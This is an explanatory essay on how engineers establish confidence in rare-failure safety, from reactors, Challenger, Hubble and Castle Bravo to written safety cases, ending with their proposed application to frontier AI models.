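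Collins, who spent his working life in the nuclear industry, criticizes Downer and denies that reactors are a special case. He argues that every engineering failure shows some design assessment was wrong, yet people did not stop building dams after 1,645 failed in the United States. In China, the Banqiao dam was supposed to withstand a once-in-1,000-years flood, but a once-in-2,000-years flood hit it in 1975, and the disaster killed about 230,000 people by Collins's figures. Engineers learned from those failures, and he says nuclear engineers have learned from theirs. A LessWrong article, *Book Review*, discusses a history of nuclear regulation by Tom Wellock, the American regulator's official historian. It finds a similar message in the book, that safety gradually improved, largely because people got better at quantifying risks.

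Collins agrees with Downer on the central point, though. He does not think anyone can calculate a probability as low as one in a million per year, because nobody can list every way an accident might happen. He guesses that the limit is around one in 10,000. He still values the calculations because they expose weak points, such as a system that needs another pump.

A larger and more uniform fleet would help, but not enough. France built 34 reactors of broadly one type. If each ran for 40 years without a meltdown, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that meltdowns happen less than once in about 450 reactor-years. Engineers can also learn a good deal from near misses and component failures, which are more frequent, but these can't reveal an accident sequence that nobody has thought of and that has not yet begun to happen.

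Downer and Ramana also quote the historian Edward Constant's objection that "most of our stuff more or less works most of the time". They accept this for most engineering, but it is a poor defence of a claim about millions of years, which requires much greater reliability. None of this shows that reactors are too dangerous to build. A government could accept Collins's one in 10,000 and plan for the resulting accidents, but it would then have to stop treating meltdowns as practically impossible.

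### Twenty-four successful Shuttle launches

Even a real service record can mislead. The Space Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger broke apart after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

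The engineers' figure agreed with the record of similar rockets. Of nearly 2,900 earlier flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. The managers argued that a crewed vehicle had to be much safer than that, but needing a lower failure rate is not evidence of having achieved one.

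The 24 successes could hardly show whether the engineers or the managers were right. The Shuttle had a 79% chance of such a record if the engineers were right, and was almost certain to achieve it if the managers were. The record therefore favoured the managers by only about 5 to 4. By the time the Shuttle retired in 2011, NASA had lost two orbiters in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

A closer look at the successful flights would have been more informative. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the sections of the booster rockets, and hot gas had partly burned through them on several flights that NASA counted as successes. In one case the damage went a third of the way to the depth at which tests suggested a ring would fail. Officials described this as a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that a bridge has no safety factor if its beams crack a third of the way through under a load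 that should not crack them. The designers had not expected the rings to erode, so any erosion was evidence of a problem. Because nobody understood the cause, nobody could predict how deep the damage would be on the next flight.

The record also included no launch as cold as Challenger's, when the air temperature was 36°F (about 2°C), some 15 degrees Fahrenheit below the previous low. The cold mattered because cold rubber is slow to spring back and close a gap. Downer suggests that Challenger may have been partly an epistemic accident, because complex machines always depart from predictions in many small ways and engineers could not have known beforehand which departure was dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold the evening before the launch. Nobody had evidence that the joint would hold,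 although the engineers could not prove that it would fail.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 first flew in 1967, and the company updated it repeatedly. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to the existing design, the kind of slow change that Downer credits with making aviation safe. Pilots of the previous model could switch to the MAX after a short computer course.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher on the wing, which in some conditions made the nose rise more easily. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down so that the aircraft would handle like its predecessor. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the oncoming air. A faulty sensor of this kind mainly caused false warnings on earlier models, but on the MAX it could make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. A MAX crashed in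 Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

Most of the aircraft resembled earlier 737s, but their record included no flights with this program. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unexpected movement of the nose, and had tested this in a simulator. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, those tests did not simulate a faulty sensor, which would also have set off several alarms. The pilots in the two accidents had to deal with the alarms and the nose movement at the same time.

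Downer attributes the crashes to avoidable design shortcomings, so he does not count them among the accidents that no analysis could have prevented. But they illustrate a weakness in the system he describes. Regulators examine a "new" design far more closely than a "light modification", and no rule can define the exact boundary between the two. The manufacturer saves a great deal of money if its design is classed as a light modification.

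### When a record carries over

An existing design's record applies to a new one if the two are alike in everything that could cause the failure in question. This includes how they are used as well as how they are built. Ariane 5 reused Ariane 4's guidance software but flew a different path, and the 737 MAX required something new of its pilots. Engineers also have to look for the differences, especially where a new part acts on old ones.

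The old record must be long enough to support the claim, include the harsh conditions that the new design will meet, and list near misses as well as disasters. Unexplained damage should count against a design even when no one is hurt.

The same safety record can support one claim and be too short to support another. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* (2025) complains that Britain's regulator was not satisfied with a reactor design GE Hitachi proposed for Wales in 2013, although four such reactors in Japan had a flawless safety record and had survived earthquakes stronger than any in British history. Surviving those earthquakes is good evidence that the design could withstand British ones. But the four reactors had run for only about 40 years in total, which is far too short to show that meltdowns are rare.

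Doubt about the likeness can easily outweigh everything in the record. Suppose an airliner's flight controls have failed catastrophically once in a billion hours, and engineers are 99% sure that a modification is harmless. If they are wrong, the new version will fail once in 100,000 hours. Its expected failure rate is then

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁷ per hour,

or about 100 times the old rate. To keep the added risk below one in a billion, the engineers would have to be more than 99.99% sure that the modification was harmless, and the old aircraft's flying hours can't give them that. A million hours without a failure in the new version would almost rule out a flaw this serious. A fleet of 350 aircraft would fly those hours in about a year, with passengers on board.

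## Confidence from calculation and safety margins

An airline can fly a modified aircraft for a million hours and correct the flaws that appear, but the builders of a spacecraft usually get one attempt. NASA's Parker Solar Probe flies through the corona, the sun's outer atmosphere, and nobody could try its instruments there first. They worked anyway. A physicist whose colleagues built one of its components describes the usual method in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) It goes like this:

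1. Engineers write down exactly what the device must do, and in what temperatures, vibrations and loads.
2. They build a model that predicts the performance of the whole from the properties of its parts, including what happens when a part fails.
3. They test the parts in every harsh condition they can reproduce, such as vacuum, radiation and heat, and compare the measurements with the model's predictions.
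4. They add margins and spare parts to cover variation, failures and whatever the model leaves out.

The tests in the third step check the model as well as the part. Suppose a model predicts that a steel cable will stretch 4 mm under half its load and 8 mm under its full load. On the test stand it stretches 4 mm and then 9.5 mm, and it doesn't break. The cable has passed, but the model's prediction for full load was wrong. Something happens at high loads that the designers haven't understood, so they can't rely on the model for conditions that nobody can test. The Shuttle's eroded O-rings were a similar warning.

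According to the essay, engineers don't really count on a device, even after all this, until it has been through realistic full-scale tests. The Parker component was an unavoidable exception.

### A factor of two

A *safety factor* is the load a design can bear divided by the load its designers expect. A cable that can hold 20 tonnes and is expected to lift 10 has a safety factor of 2 and a margin of 10 tonnes. It will still hold if the actual load is 80% higher than expected.

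How safe that makes the cable depends on how much the load and the strength vary. Suppose loads average 10 tonnes with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) of 1.5 tonnes, and cables of this type average 20 tonnes in strength with a standard deviation of 2. If the two vary independently, the gap between them averages 10 tonnes, with a standard deviation of

√(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5 tonnes.

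The cable breaks if the gap falls below zero, which is 4 standard deviations below its average. If both quantities follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, that happens about once in 32,000 lifts. If both spreads double, the safety factor is still 2, but zero is only 2 standard deviations below the average gap, and the cable breaks about once in 44 lifts. To get back to one in 32,000, the designer needs an average strength of 30 tonnes, which is a safety factor of 3.

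Designers often use a round safety factor like 2 because they don't know very well how much loads and strengths vary. The factor has to cover both that variation and errors in the model, and it only helps with errors that affect the quantity it multiplies. Making the Millennium Bridge stronger, for example, would not by itself have stopped it from swaying.

### Understanding or testing

In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), some contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI do what people intend, disagreed about which part of this method matters most. They were discussing whether anyone could safely build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it would be beneficial. John Wentworth (johnswentworth) thought catastrophe was nearly inevitable without one.

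Another participant asked how this fit with the rest of engineering, where confidence in safety comes mostly from "comprehensive, expensive testing", such as wind tunnels for rockets and crash tests for cars. Wentworth replied that he knew of no branch of engineering like that. In every one he had studied, engineers start from the principles that govern a system and design something they already expect to be safe. Testing is a double-check that catches simple mistakes, such as mixing up metric and other units, and phenomena the designers overlooked, such as the effect of wind on a bridge.

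Proofs mattered to him mainly as evidence of understanding. For example, a programmer who understands that a list is in order when a small set of pairwise comparisons holds has most of what she needs to write a sorting program and prove that it works. People who can't prove anything about their system probably don't understand it well enough to predict what it will do. He also discussed safety factors. A bridge designer knows that a stronger beam is safer, but he wrote that nobody even knew which number to double to make AI safer.

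His opponent answered that notions like deception have no definition exact enough for a proof, although people can recognise the clear cases. Someone who watches Bob talk to Alice may well be able to tell whether he is manipulating her, but a proof that he never will has to cover every possible conversation. A third participant objected that good behaviour from an AI weak enough to test does not guarantee good behaviour from a stronger one.

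Wentworth is right that designers get their expectations from understanding rather than from testing random designs. Even wind-tunnel results from a small scale model are useless without a theory for scaling them up. But calling testing a "double-check" understates its importance. The FAA does not approve an engine on its designer's calculations alone, and the errors Wentworth leaves for testing to catch can destroy machines. If engineers can't test the whole system, they have to rely more on understanding, since only a model can connect tests of the parts with the behaviour of the whole. They also have fewer chances to correct that model, so it is more important to know how wrong it could be.

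### Warheads without explosions

The United States stopped explosive nuclear tests in 1992 but kept its weapons, which are aging. According to the National Academies, the directors of the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia) must write to the Secretary of Energy every year assessing whether the weapons are safe, reliable and effective, and whether explosive tests need to resume. Since 2001 the laboratories have based part of that judgement on a framework called *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU). GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes QMU as the principal method that the government's nuclear weapons agency has endorsed.

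Analysts divide the explosion into stages and look for *gates*, conditions that one stage must meet for the next to work. For each gate they estimate a margin M, the distance between the value they expect and the value at which the weapon would fail. They also estimate U, the uncertainty in those two values. They draw on computer simulations, experiments without a nuclear explosion, and the records of old tests. If the ratio M/U is comfortably above 1, the weapon should pass the gate even if the estimates are off by as much as the analysts think possible.

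With made-up numbers, suppose a stage must deliver at least 100 units of energy and the model predicts 130, so M is 30. The prediction could be wrong by 12 units and the requirement by 9. If both errors could be at their worst together, U is 21 and M/U is about 1.4. If they are independent, the analysts can combine them as with the cable:

U = √(12² + 9²) = 15, so M/U = 2.

Now suppose the stage loses one unit a year to ageing. The margin shrinks to the size of the uncertainty after 9 years on the cautious calculation and after 15 on the other. Such loss of margin is a practical concern for the plutonium cores of American warheads, known as pits. JASON (2026), a group of scientists that advises the government, defines a pit's lifetime as the time until ageing causes an unacceptable loss of margin. That time differs between weapons.

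The meaning of the ratio also depends on how analysts define U. If U is one standard deviation of a normal distribution, an M/U of 2 leaves a 1 in 44 chance of missing the gate. If U is three standard deviations, the same ratio leaves a chance of about 1 in a billion.

Congress asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, to review the method. Its panel called QMU "sound and valuable" but found a good deal missing:

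- The laboratories had not identified all the gates and their margins, and did not report M and U for every gate they considered critical.
- Their methods for finding uncertainties, adding them up and following them through a calculation needed more work.
- They used different definitions and had written down too little about how they applied the method, which made it hard for outsiders to follow.
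- The results relied on expert judgement, so they depended on keeping good weapons designers on the staff.

The panel also wanted the laboratories to try a "probability of frequency" format, which separates how often a weapon would fail from how sure anyone is of that figure. Oppenheimer's estimate that one bomb in fifteen would fizzle was a frequency, and he could have been more or less confident in it.

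The incomplete list of gates is the most worrying of these findings, because a weapon can have a good ratio at every gate on the list and fail at one that nobody thought of. This is less likely because the existing designs are descended from weapons that exploded in tests, so the analysts mostly have to work out the effects of age and small changes. The National Research Council's panel relied on the same point when it considered a proposed new warhead. It thought the laboratories could in principle certify one without a test explosion if its design was "close" enough to tested ones, but asked them to find a way to measure closeness.

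### Webb and Hubble

The James Webb Space Telescope was too wide to fit in its rocket, so NASA launched it folded in December 2021. It opened on the way to a point 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, where no astronaut could repair it. NASA's engineers counted 344 single points of failure, meaning places where one fault could ruin the mission.

With so many items, each one has to be extremely reliable. If every item had an independent one in 1,000 chance of failing, all 344 would work only 71% of the time. For a 99% chance of success, each would have to fail less than about once in 34,000 attempts, and by the 3/p rule engineers would need some 100,000 faultless trials of every item to show that. They could rehearse the unfolding only a few times, on the ground and in Earth's gravity, so most of their confidence had to come from knowing how each mechanism worked and how much force or travel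 it had to spare. Everything opened correctly, but this is weak evidence that the chance of success was as high as 99%, because a telescope with a 71% chance would probably have opened too.

NASA's earlier space telescope, Hubble, failed in a simpler way. Soon after its launch in April 1990, astronomers found they could not focus it. In *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (NASA, 1990), an investigation board traced the fault to the main mirror. The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had polished the mirror very precisely into the wrong shape. It was too flat towards the edge, by about ten times the permitted error.

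The polishers had relied on a device called a reflective null corrector to reveal any departure from the right shape. It contained a lens and two small mirrors, and the lens was 1.3 mm out of place. Technicians had set the spacing with a measuring rod, using a beam of light to find the rod's end, but the beam reflected off a cap covering the rod instead. Nobody at the company checked the device's dimensions after assembling it. The company then used the same device to approve the finished mirror, so the approval could not reveal the device's own error, just as Roxanne cannot test her fuel gauge by reading it.

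Two other instruments showed the error before launch. One imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror and revealed that the main device was faulty. The other, built only from lenses, showed that the mirror was wrong. Senior staff dismissed the conflicting data, blaming a faulty piece of test equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990).

They had a reason to trust the main device more, since it was the only one designed to measure the mirror to the full precision required. But an invented calculation shows how little that should have counted. Suppose the main device had a 1% chance of a gross error and each of the others had 10%. Suppose also that if both of the others were faulty, there was a one in ten chance that their errors would tell the same story. Then

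main device wrong, others right: 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081

main device right, others wrong in the same way: 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00099.

The odds are about 8 to 1 that the trusted device was the faulty one. A crude instrument can detect an error ten times too large, even though it isn't precise enough to certify a fine mirror. NASA's board found that people had considered some simple tests for gross errors and rejected them, at a time when cost and schedule were a great concern. The design scientists who could have interpreted the conflicting results testified that they had never heard of those results.

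### Igniting the atmosphere

When Conant briefly thought that Trinity had ignited the atmosphere, the only reason to believe otherwise was a calculation. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* recounts that Edward Teller raised the possibility early in the project and took it to other physicists, including Hans Bethe. Air is mostly nitrogen. If two nitrogen nuclei collide hard enough, they can react and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread. A smaller trial bomb would not have settled the question, because it might not have been hot enough to start the reaction.

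Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the analysis in 1946. They compared how fast hot air would gain energy from nuclear reactions with how fast it would lose energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Air is transparent to this radiation, so the energy escapes.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists assumed the worst wherever they were unsure. They assumed that nuclei would react almost every time they touched, and that all the energy released would stay where it could heat the air. They also checked other reactions that might add to the burning, including those of hydrogen in the steam that an explosion could raise from the sea.

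Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio between them, which they called the "safety factor", was lowest at over 100 billion degrees, where it was about 1.6. Reaching such temperatures would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres, according to the summary of their report in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, and in a fireball that large a further process would drain energy from the electrons. A bridge designer would want a factor above 1.6, but would apply it to a best estimate, whereas this margin remained after a series of deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The report still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

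A calculation from the same laboratory went wrong eight years later. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, and *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the predicted range as 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. The designers had counted on energy from only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, but the other, lithium-7, also reacted and contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

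The designers knew the relevant physics and that the stakes were high. A safety factor of 2 on their best estimate would have prepared them for 12 megatons, which was still too low. They had tried to predict what would happen, whereas the ignition analysis only had to show that something would not happen. The second task is often easier, because an analyst can exaggerate the effect of every known reaction and check whether the conclusion still holds. However, this method does not protect against a reaction that nobody has included.

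### When the argument may be wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this figure is the risk if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument. The catastrophe can happen in two ways that exclude each other, with A true or with A false, and the probability of each is the chance of that situation multiplied by the risk within it:

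P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The report supplies only P(X | A). Suppose that there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is one in 100. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the risk in the report, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. A more detailed version of the same calculation that reduced 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would make no practical difference. The cable's one in 32,000 is also a conditional figure, though with a risk that large a small chance of a flaw matters less.

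Physicists assessing the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had to consider whether it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of them spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Nobody can be that sure an argument is right, so the number holds only if he understood the physics correctly, and it is no guide to how worried anyone should be.

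Ord and colleagues agree that, with a middling estimate, a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. They also answer the objection that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to destroy it. They then apply the formula to their own paper. In the paper's example, both unknown probabilities are one in 1,000, which raises the risk from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. If there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and readers should take the report at face value, the risk is still about 10⁻⁷.

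### Estimating the two unknown numbers

Ord and colleagues start from the chance that an argument is flawed. They say a sound argument needs an adequate theory, an adequate model based on that theory, and correct calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old failed because of its theory, since nobody yet knew about the heat from radioactivity. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model. The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric.

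We have only rough statistics on how often calculations are wrong. Hospital staff make dose errors in about 1 to 2% of the drugs they give, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals had mistakes. Ord and colleagues think one mistake per 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. One study estimated that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so the share of papers with errors may be higher.

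It may also be too high for a safety report that several teams have checked. Many flaws do not invalidate the conclusion. Counting them as flaws raises P(not A) but lowers P(X | not A), so an assessor has to use the same definition of "flawed" for both probabilities.

A long argument gives more opportunities for error. Before an American collider opened in 2000, physicists put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter", a hypothetical and more stable kind of matter, below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap. The safety case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind for billions of years, but anyone alive to consider the question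 would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap with a different argument that gave an even lower risk, so the flaw did not change the conclusion.

Assessors can estimate the number of errors in the argument better by having two teams review it independently than by borrowing rates from hospitals. Suppose one team finds 6 errors and the other finds 5, of which 3 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's errors, so it probably found about half of all the errors there are. Its 5 errors therefore suggest a total of about 10, of which the two teams together have found 8. Software inspectors use this method, which biologists developed for counting animals. It underestimates the total if some errors are hard for everyone to see.

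The risk if the argument fails, P(X | not A), is harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues say that people have "very little idea" of it for the Large Hadron Collider, and instead work backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. A disaster would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths in return for the collider's discoveries, the chance of a flaw in the argument multiplied by the risk given a flaw must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the chance of a flaw were only one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and Ord and colleagues wanted an argument for a figure that low.

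One check is to imagine deleting the argument and ask what the remaining evidence supports. The answer depends on expert judgement, and experts' estimates can differ by factors of 100. In reply to a similar worry, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers can't avoid such rough figures when they have to choose, because doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had no large trials to rely on either. A rough figure is enough to show whether the risk is nearer one in 100,000 or one in a billion, provided the experts give a range and defend its pessimistic end.

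If one argument is wrong, the remaining evidence may include a second. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black hole the collider made would evaporate at once. If that was wrong, a lasting black hole would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would long ago have made charged ones that stopped inside the Earth. If that was wrong too, either a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or cosmic rays would already have created similar black holes that destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

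In the example with a risk of one in 100,000, suppose assessors find a second argument that would fail only one time in 100 when the first one does. The contribution from flawed arguments falls from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance that both arguments fail for the same reason, such as a shared mistake in physics, that chance contributes 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶, ten times as much. A third argument from the same physics would hardly reduce that contribution, but one based on old stars might.

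## Safety cases: the written argument for release

The physicists who assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider gave several arguments because any one of them might have been wrong. In many industries, engineers have to put arguments like these in a document called a safety case before a regulator lets them run a plant or a railway. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Tests, proofs, service records and calculations each support only part of that conclusion, so the writers have to explain how together they support all of it.

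### A machine that warms blood

A hypothetical machine warms refrigerated blood before a transfusion. Blood that gets too hot can harm the patient. The *top claim* of its safety case is that, on a hospital ward, the machine will overheat blood at most once in 100,000 transfusions.

Two *sub-claims* support the top claim. The temperature controller lets the blood get too hot at most once in 1,000 transfusions, and when it does, a separate cut-out switch fails to stop the heating at most 1 time in 100. The *argument* linking them to the top claim is a multiplication: 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000. The *evidence* is 3,000 trial transfusions without overheating, and 300 trials in which engineers disabled the controller and the switch worked every time. By the 3/p rule, these results support each sub-claim with 95% confidence.

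A *defeater* is a stated reason why a step might fail. Suppose a reviewer raises three:

- The engineers ran the trials with salt water at room temperature, but blood comes out of a refrigerator, so the heater has to work harder on a ward. They repeat the trials with chilled fluid and get the same result, which refutes the defeater.
- The controller and the switch read the same temperature sensor. If the sensor reads too low, both fail together, and no trial could reveal this because the sensor worked in all of them. If it reads too low once in 10,000 transfusions, the machine is at least ten times worse than the top claim. The engineers can't refute this defeater, so they give the switch its own sensor and test it again.
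- The switch might stick after years of use. Nobody can wait years to find out, so the hospital agrees to replace the switch every year, and the engineers record the remaining doubt as a residual risk.

The shared sensor shows why defeaters are worth writing down. Both sub-claims had good evidence, and the flaw was in the multiplication.

### When to stop doubting

Robin Bloomfield, one of the first to propose structured safety cases, and John Rushby have developed a stricter method called Assurance 2.0. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they say the main dangers in this work are complacency and confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes.

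Their method allows only five kinds of step. A writer can make a vague claim precise, replace one claim with another, divide a claim into parts, calculate, or bring in evidence. Each step should normally be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. This usually requires a "side-claim" that states the condition on which the step depends. For the blood warmer, the side-claim is that the switch is no more likely to fail when the controller has failed. Having to write this down would probably have made the writer think of the sensor.

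Bloomfield and Rushby treat evidence similarly, asking how much it adds to what assessors already believed and whether it would also support the opposite claim. Roxanne's ten days of checking her fuel gauge against itself would fail on both counts. Bloomfield and Rushby also distinguish a measurement ("we ran these tests and found no errors") from the useful claim the assessor wants ("the program has no unreachable code"). Inferring the second from the first requires a theory of what the tests can detect.

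Assessors can accept a conclusion when it is *indefeasible*, a term from epistemology meaning that they cannot conceive of any new information that would change their judgement. They must first have refuted every defeater (a reason to doubt the argument) or accepted it as a residual risk. The standard is demanding, but it depends on the assessors' imagination, so people who think of few objections will meet it sooner. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want independent reviewers, and "counter-cases" in which somebody argues that the system is unsafe.

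The acceptable level of remaining doubt depends on the decision as well as on the machine. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much harm a wrong approval could do before anyone noticed, and whether people could recover from it. A maker of home refrigerators can use a much lighter version of the method than a maker of flight controls.

The kind of argument matters too. A safety case might need to show that a civil nuclear reactor could not explode like an atomic bomb. Showing that the core contains too little fissile material for such an explosion is a much stronger argument than calculating that a core with enough material would be very unlikely to melt into a shape that could explode.

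### Numbers for confidence

A safety case should state the assessors' confidence as well as the claim, and many researchers have tried to calculate that confidence from the structure of the argument. Suppose an assessor of the blood warmer is 95% sure of each sub-claim and 95% sure of the side-claim. The obvious calculation is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857,

or about 86% confidence in the top claim.

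That is correct only if her three doubts are independent. If all three came from one doubtful thermometer, she could be 95% sure that all three claims are true. If at most one claim could be false, she could be only 85% sure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest carrying the worst case upwards. The simplest way is to add the doubts, which gives 85% however they are connected.

With three claims the range is narrow, but real safety cases can contain hundreds. If the assessor splits each of her three claims into ten smaller ones and is 95% sure of each, multiplying gives 21%, although nothing about the machine has changed. To get back to 86%, she would have to be 99.5% sure of each small claim, and few people can tell the difference between being 95% and 99.5% sure.

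The product can also be too low, because the top claim can still be true when a sub-claim is false. For example, the controller might be slightly worse than the engineers said and the switch much better. Or the product can be much too high, because it includes only the doubts that somebody wrote down. It might also have been 86% before the reviewer noticed the shared sensor.

More elaborate methods have not solved these problems. In 2017 Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed 12 proposed techniques for calculating confidence in safety arguments. The techniques' inventors had mostly shown that a technique gave a plausible answer in one example. Graydon and Holloway altered the examples and got implausible answers from every technique. They concluded that nobody should rely on these techniques to approve a critical system until the techniques have been validated further.

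Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a "chain of confidence", in which assessors estimate how wrong they might be, then how wrong that estimate might be, and so on. It extends the calculation that allows for a flawed argument. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that the blood warmer overheats at most once in 100,000 transfusions. If that is wrong, they are 99% sure that it overheats at most once in 1,000. If that is wrong too, they assume that it always overheats. The chance that it overheats next time is then at most

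0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 0.99 × 10⁻³ + 0.1 × 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0011,

or about one in 900. Nine tenths of that comes from the one chance in 1,000 that they are wrong twice. The inputs are still guesses, but the calculation at least tells the assessors which guess to work on.

### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review and concluded in 2009 that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a very hot air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank, a danger that had existed for decades.

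The Nimrod had a safety case, which was meant to find dangers like this one. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had done most of the work on it between 2001 and 2005 for a team at the Ministry of Defence, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The analysts listed a fire hazard in that compartment but rated a fuel leak there as "improbable", despite the fleet's long history of leaks. When BAE Systems presented the work as complete in 2004, it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and according to Haddon-Cave it did not make this clear to its customer. The ministry's team and QinetiQ accepted the work without checking it properly.

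Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed it was safe saw the safety case as paperwork. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's rules, each open hazard would have been an unrefuted defeater, and nobody could have called the case finished, though such rules work only if someone reads the list of open hazards.

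### Remedies, and whether safety cases work

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that their writers would start from what could go wrong. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the danger. He thought the people who operate a system should write them instead of paying consultants. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby's counter-cases serve the same purpose, as does *eliminative argumentation*, in which engineers start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute it.

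These are sensible responses to confirmation bias, but there is little evidence on how well they work or whether safety cases make systems safer. Leveson complained that most publications explained how to write a safety case and hardly any tested whether writing one helped. William Greenwell and colleagues examined three real safety arguments in 2006 and found faulty reasoning in all of them.

Accident records don't show whether safety cases make systems safer either. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Serious leaks of oil and gas later became less common, but the industry also got a new regulator and better equipment in those years. Civil aviation has an excellent safety record, and its software developers have mostly followed detailed guidelines instead of writing a safety case for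 each program. Nobody has run a comparison that separates the effect of safety cases from these other influences.

Safety cases are therefore useful mostly because they make an argument easier to criticise. An outsider could see the open hazards in the Nimrod's documents, as Haddon-Cave eventually did, but the benefit depends on the outsider getting the documents before the accident.

### Arguments about frontier AI

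Researchers began to apply safety cases to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models, in about 2024. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments developers might make into four broad types: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

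Bloomfield and Rushby, outsiders who came from critical-systems engineering, asked among other questions, "How good does it have to be?" No test can answer this, because the answer depends on which risks a society will accept and who bears them. They report an estimate that people are 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by self-driving vehicles than by human drivers. A developer who worries only about catastrophes can miss small harms that become intolerable when millions of people use the same model.

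Engineers normally list the hazards in the place where a system will operate. The FAA, for instance, approves software only as part of a particular aircraft. A general-purpose model has no particular place of operation, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that developers work through representative uses in detail to find out whether their methods would be good enough for any of those uses.

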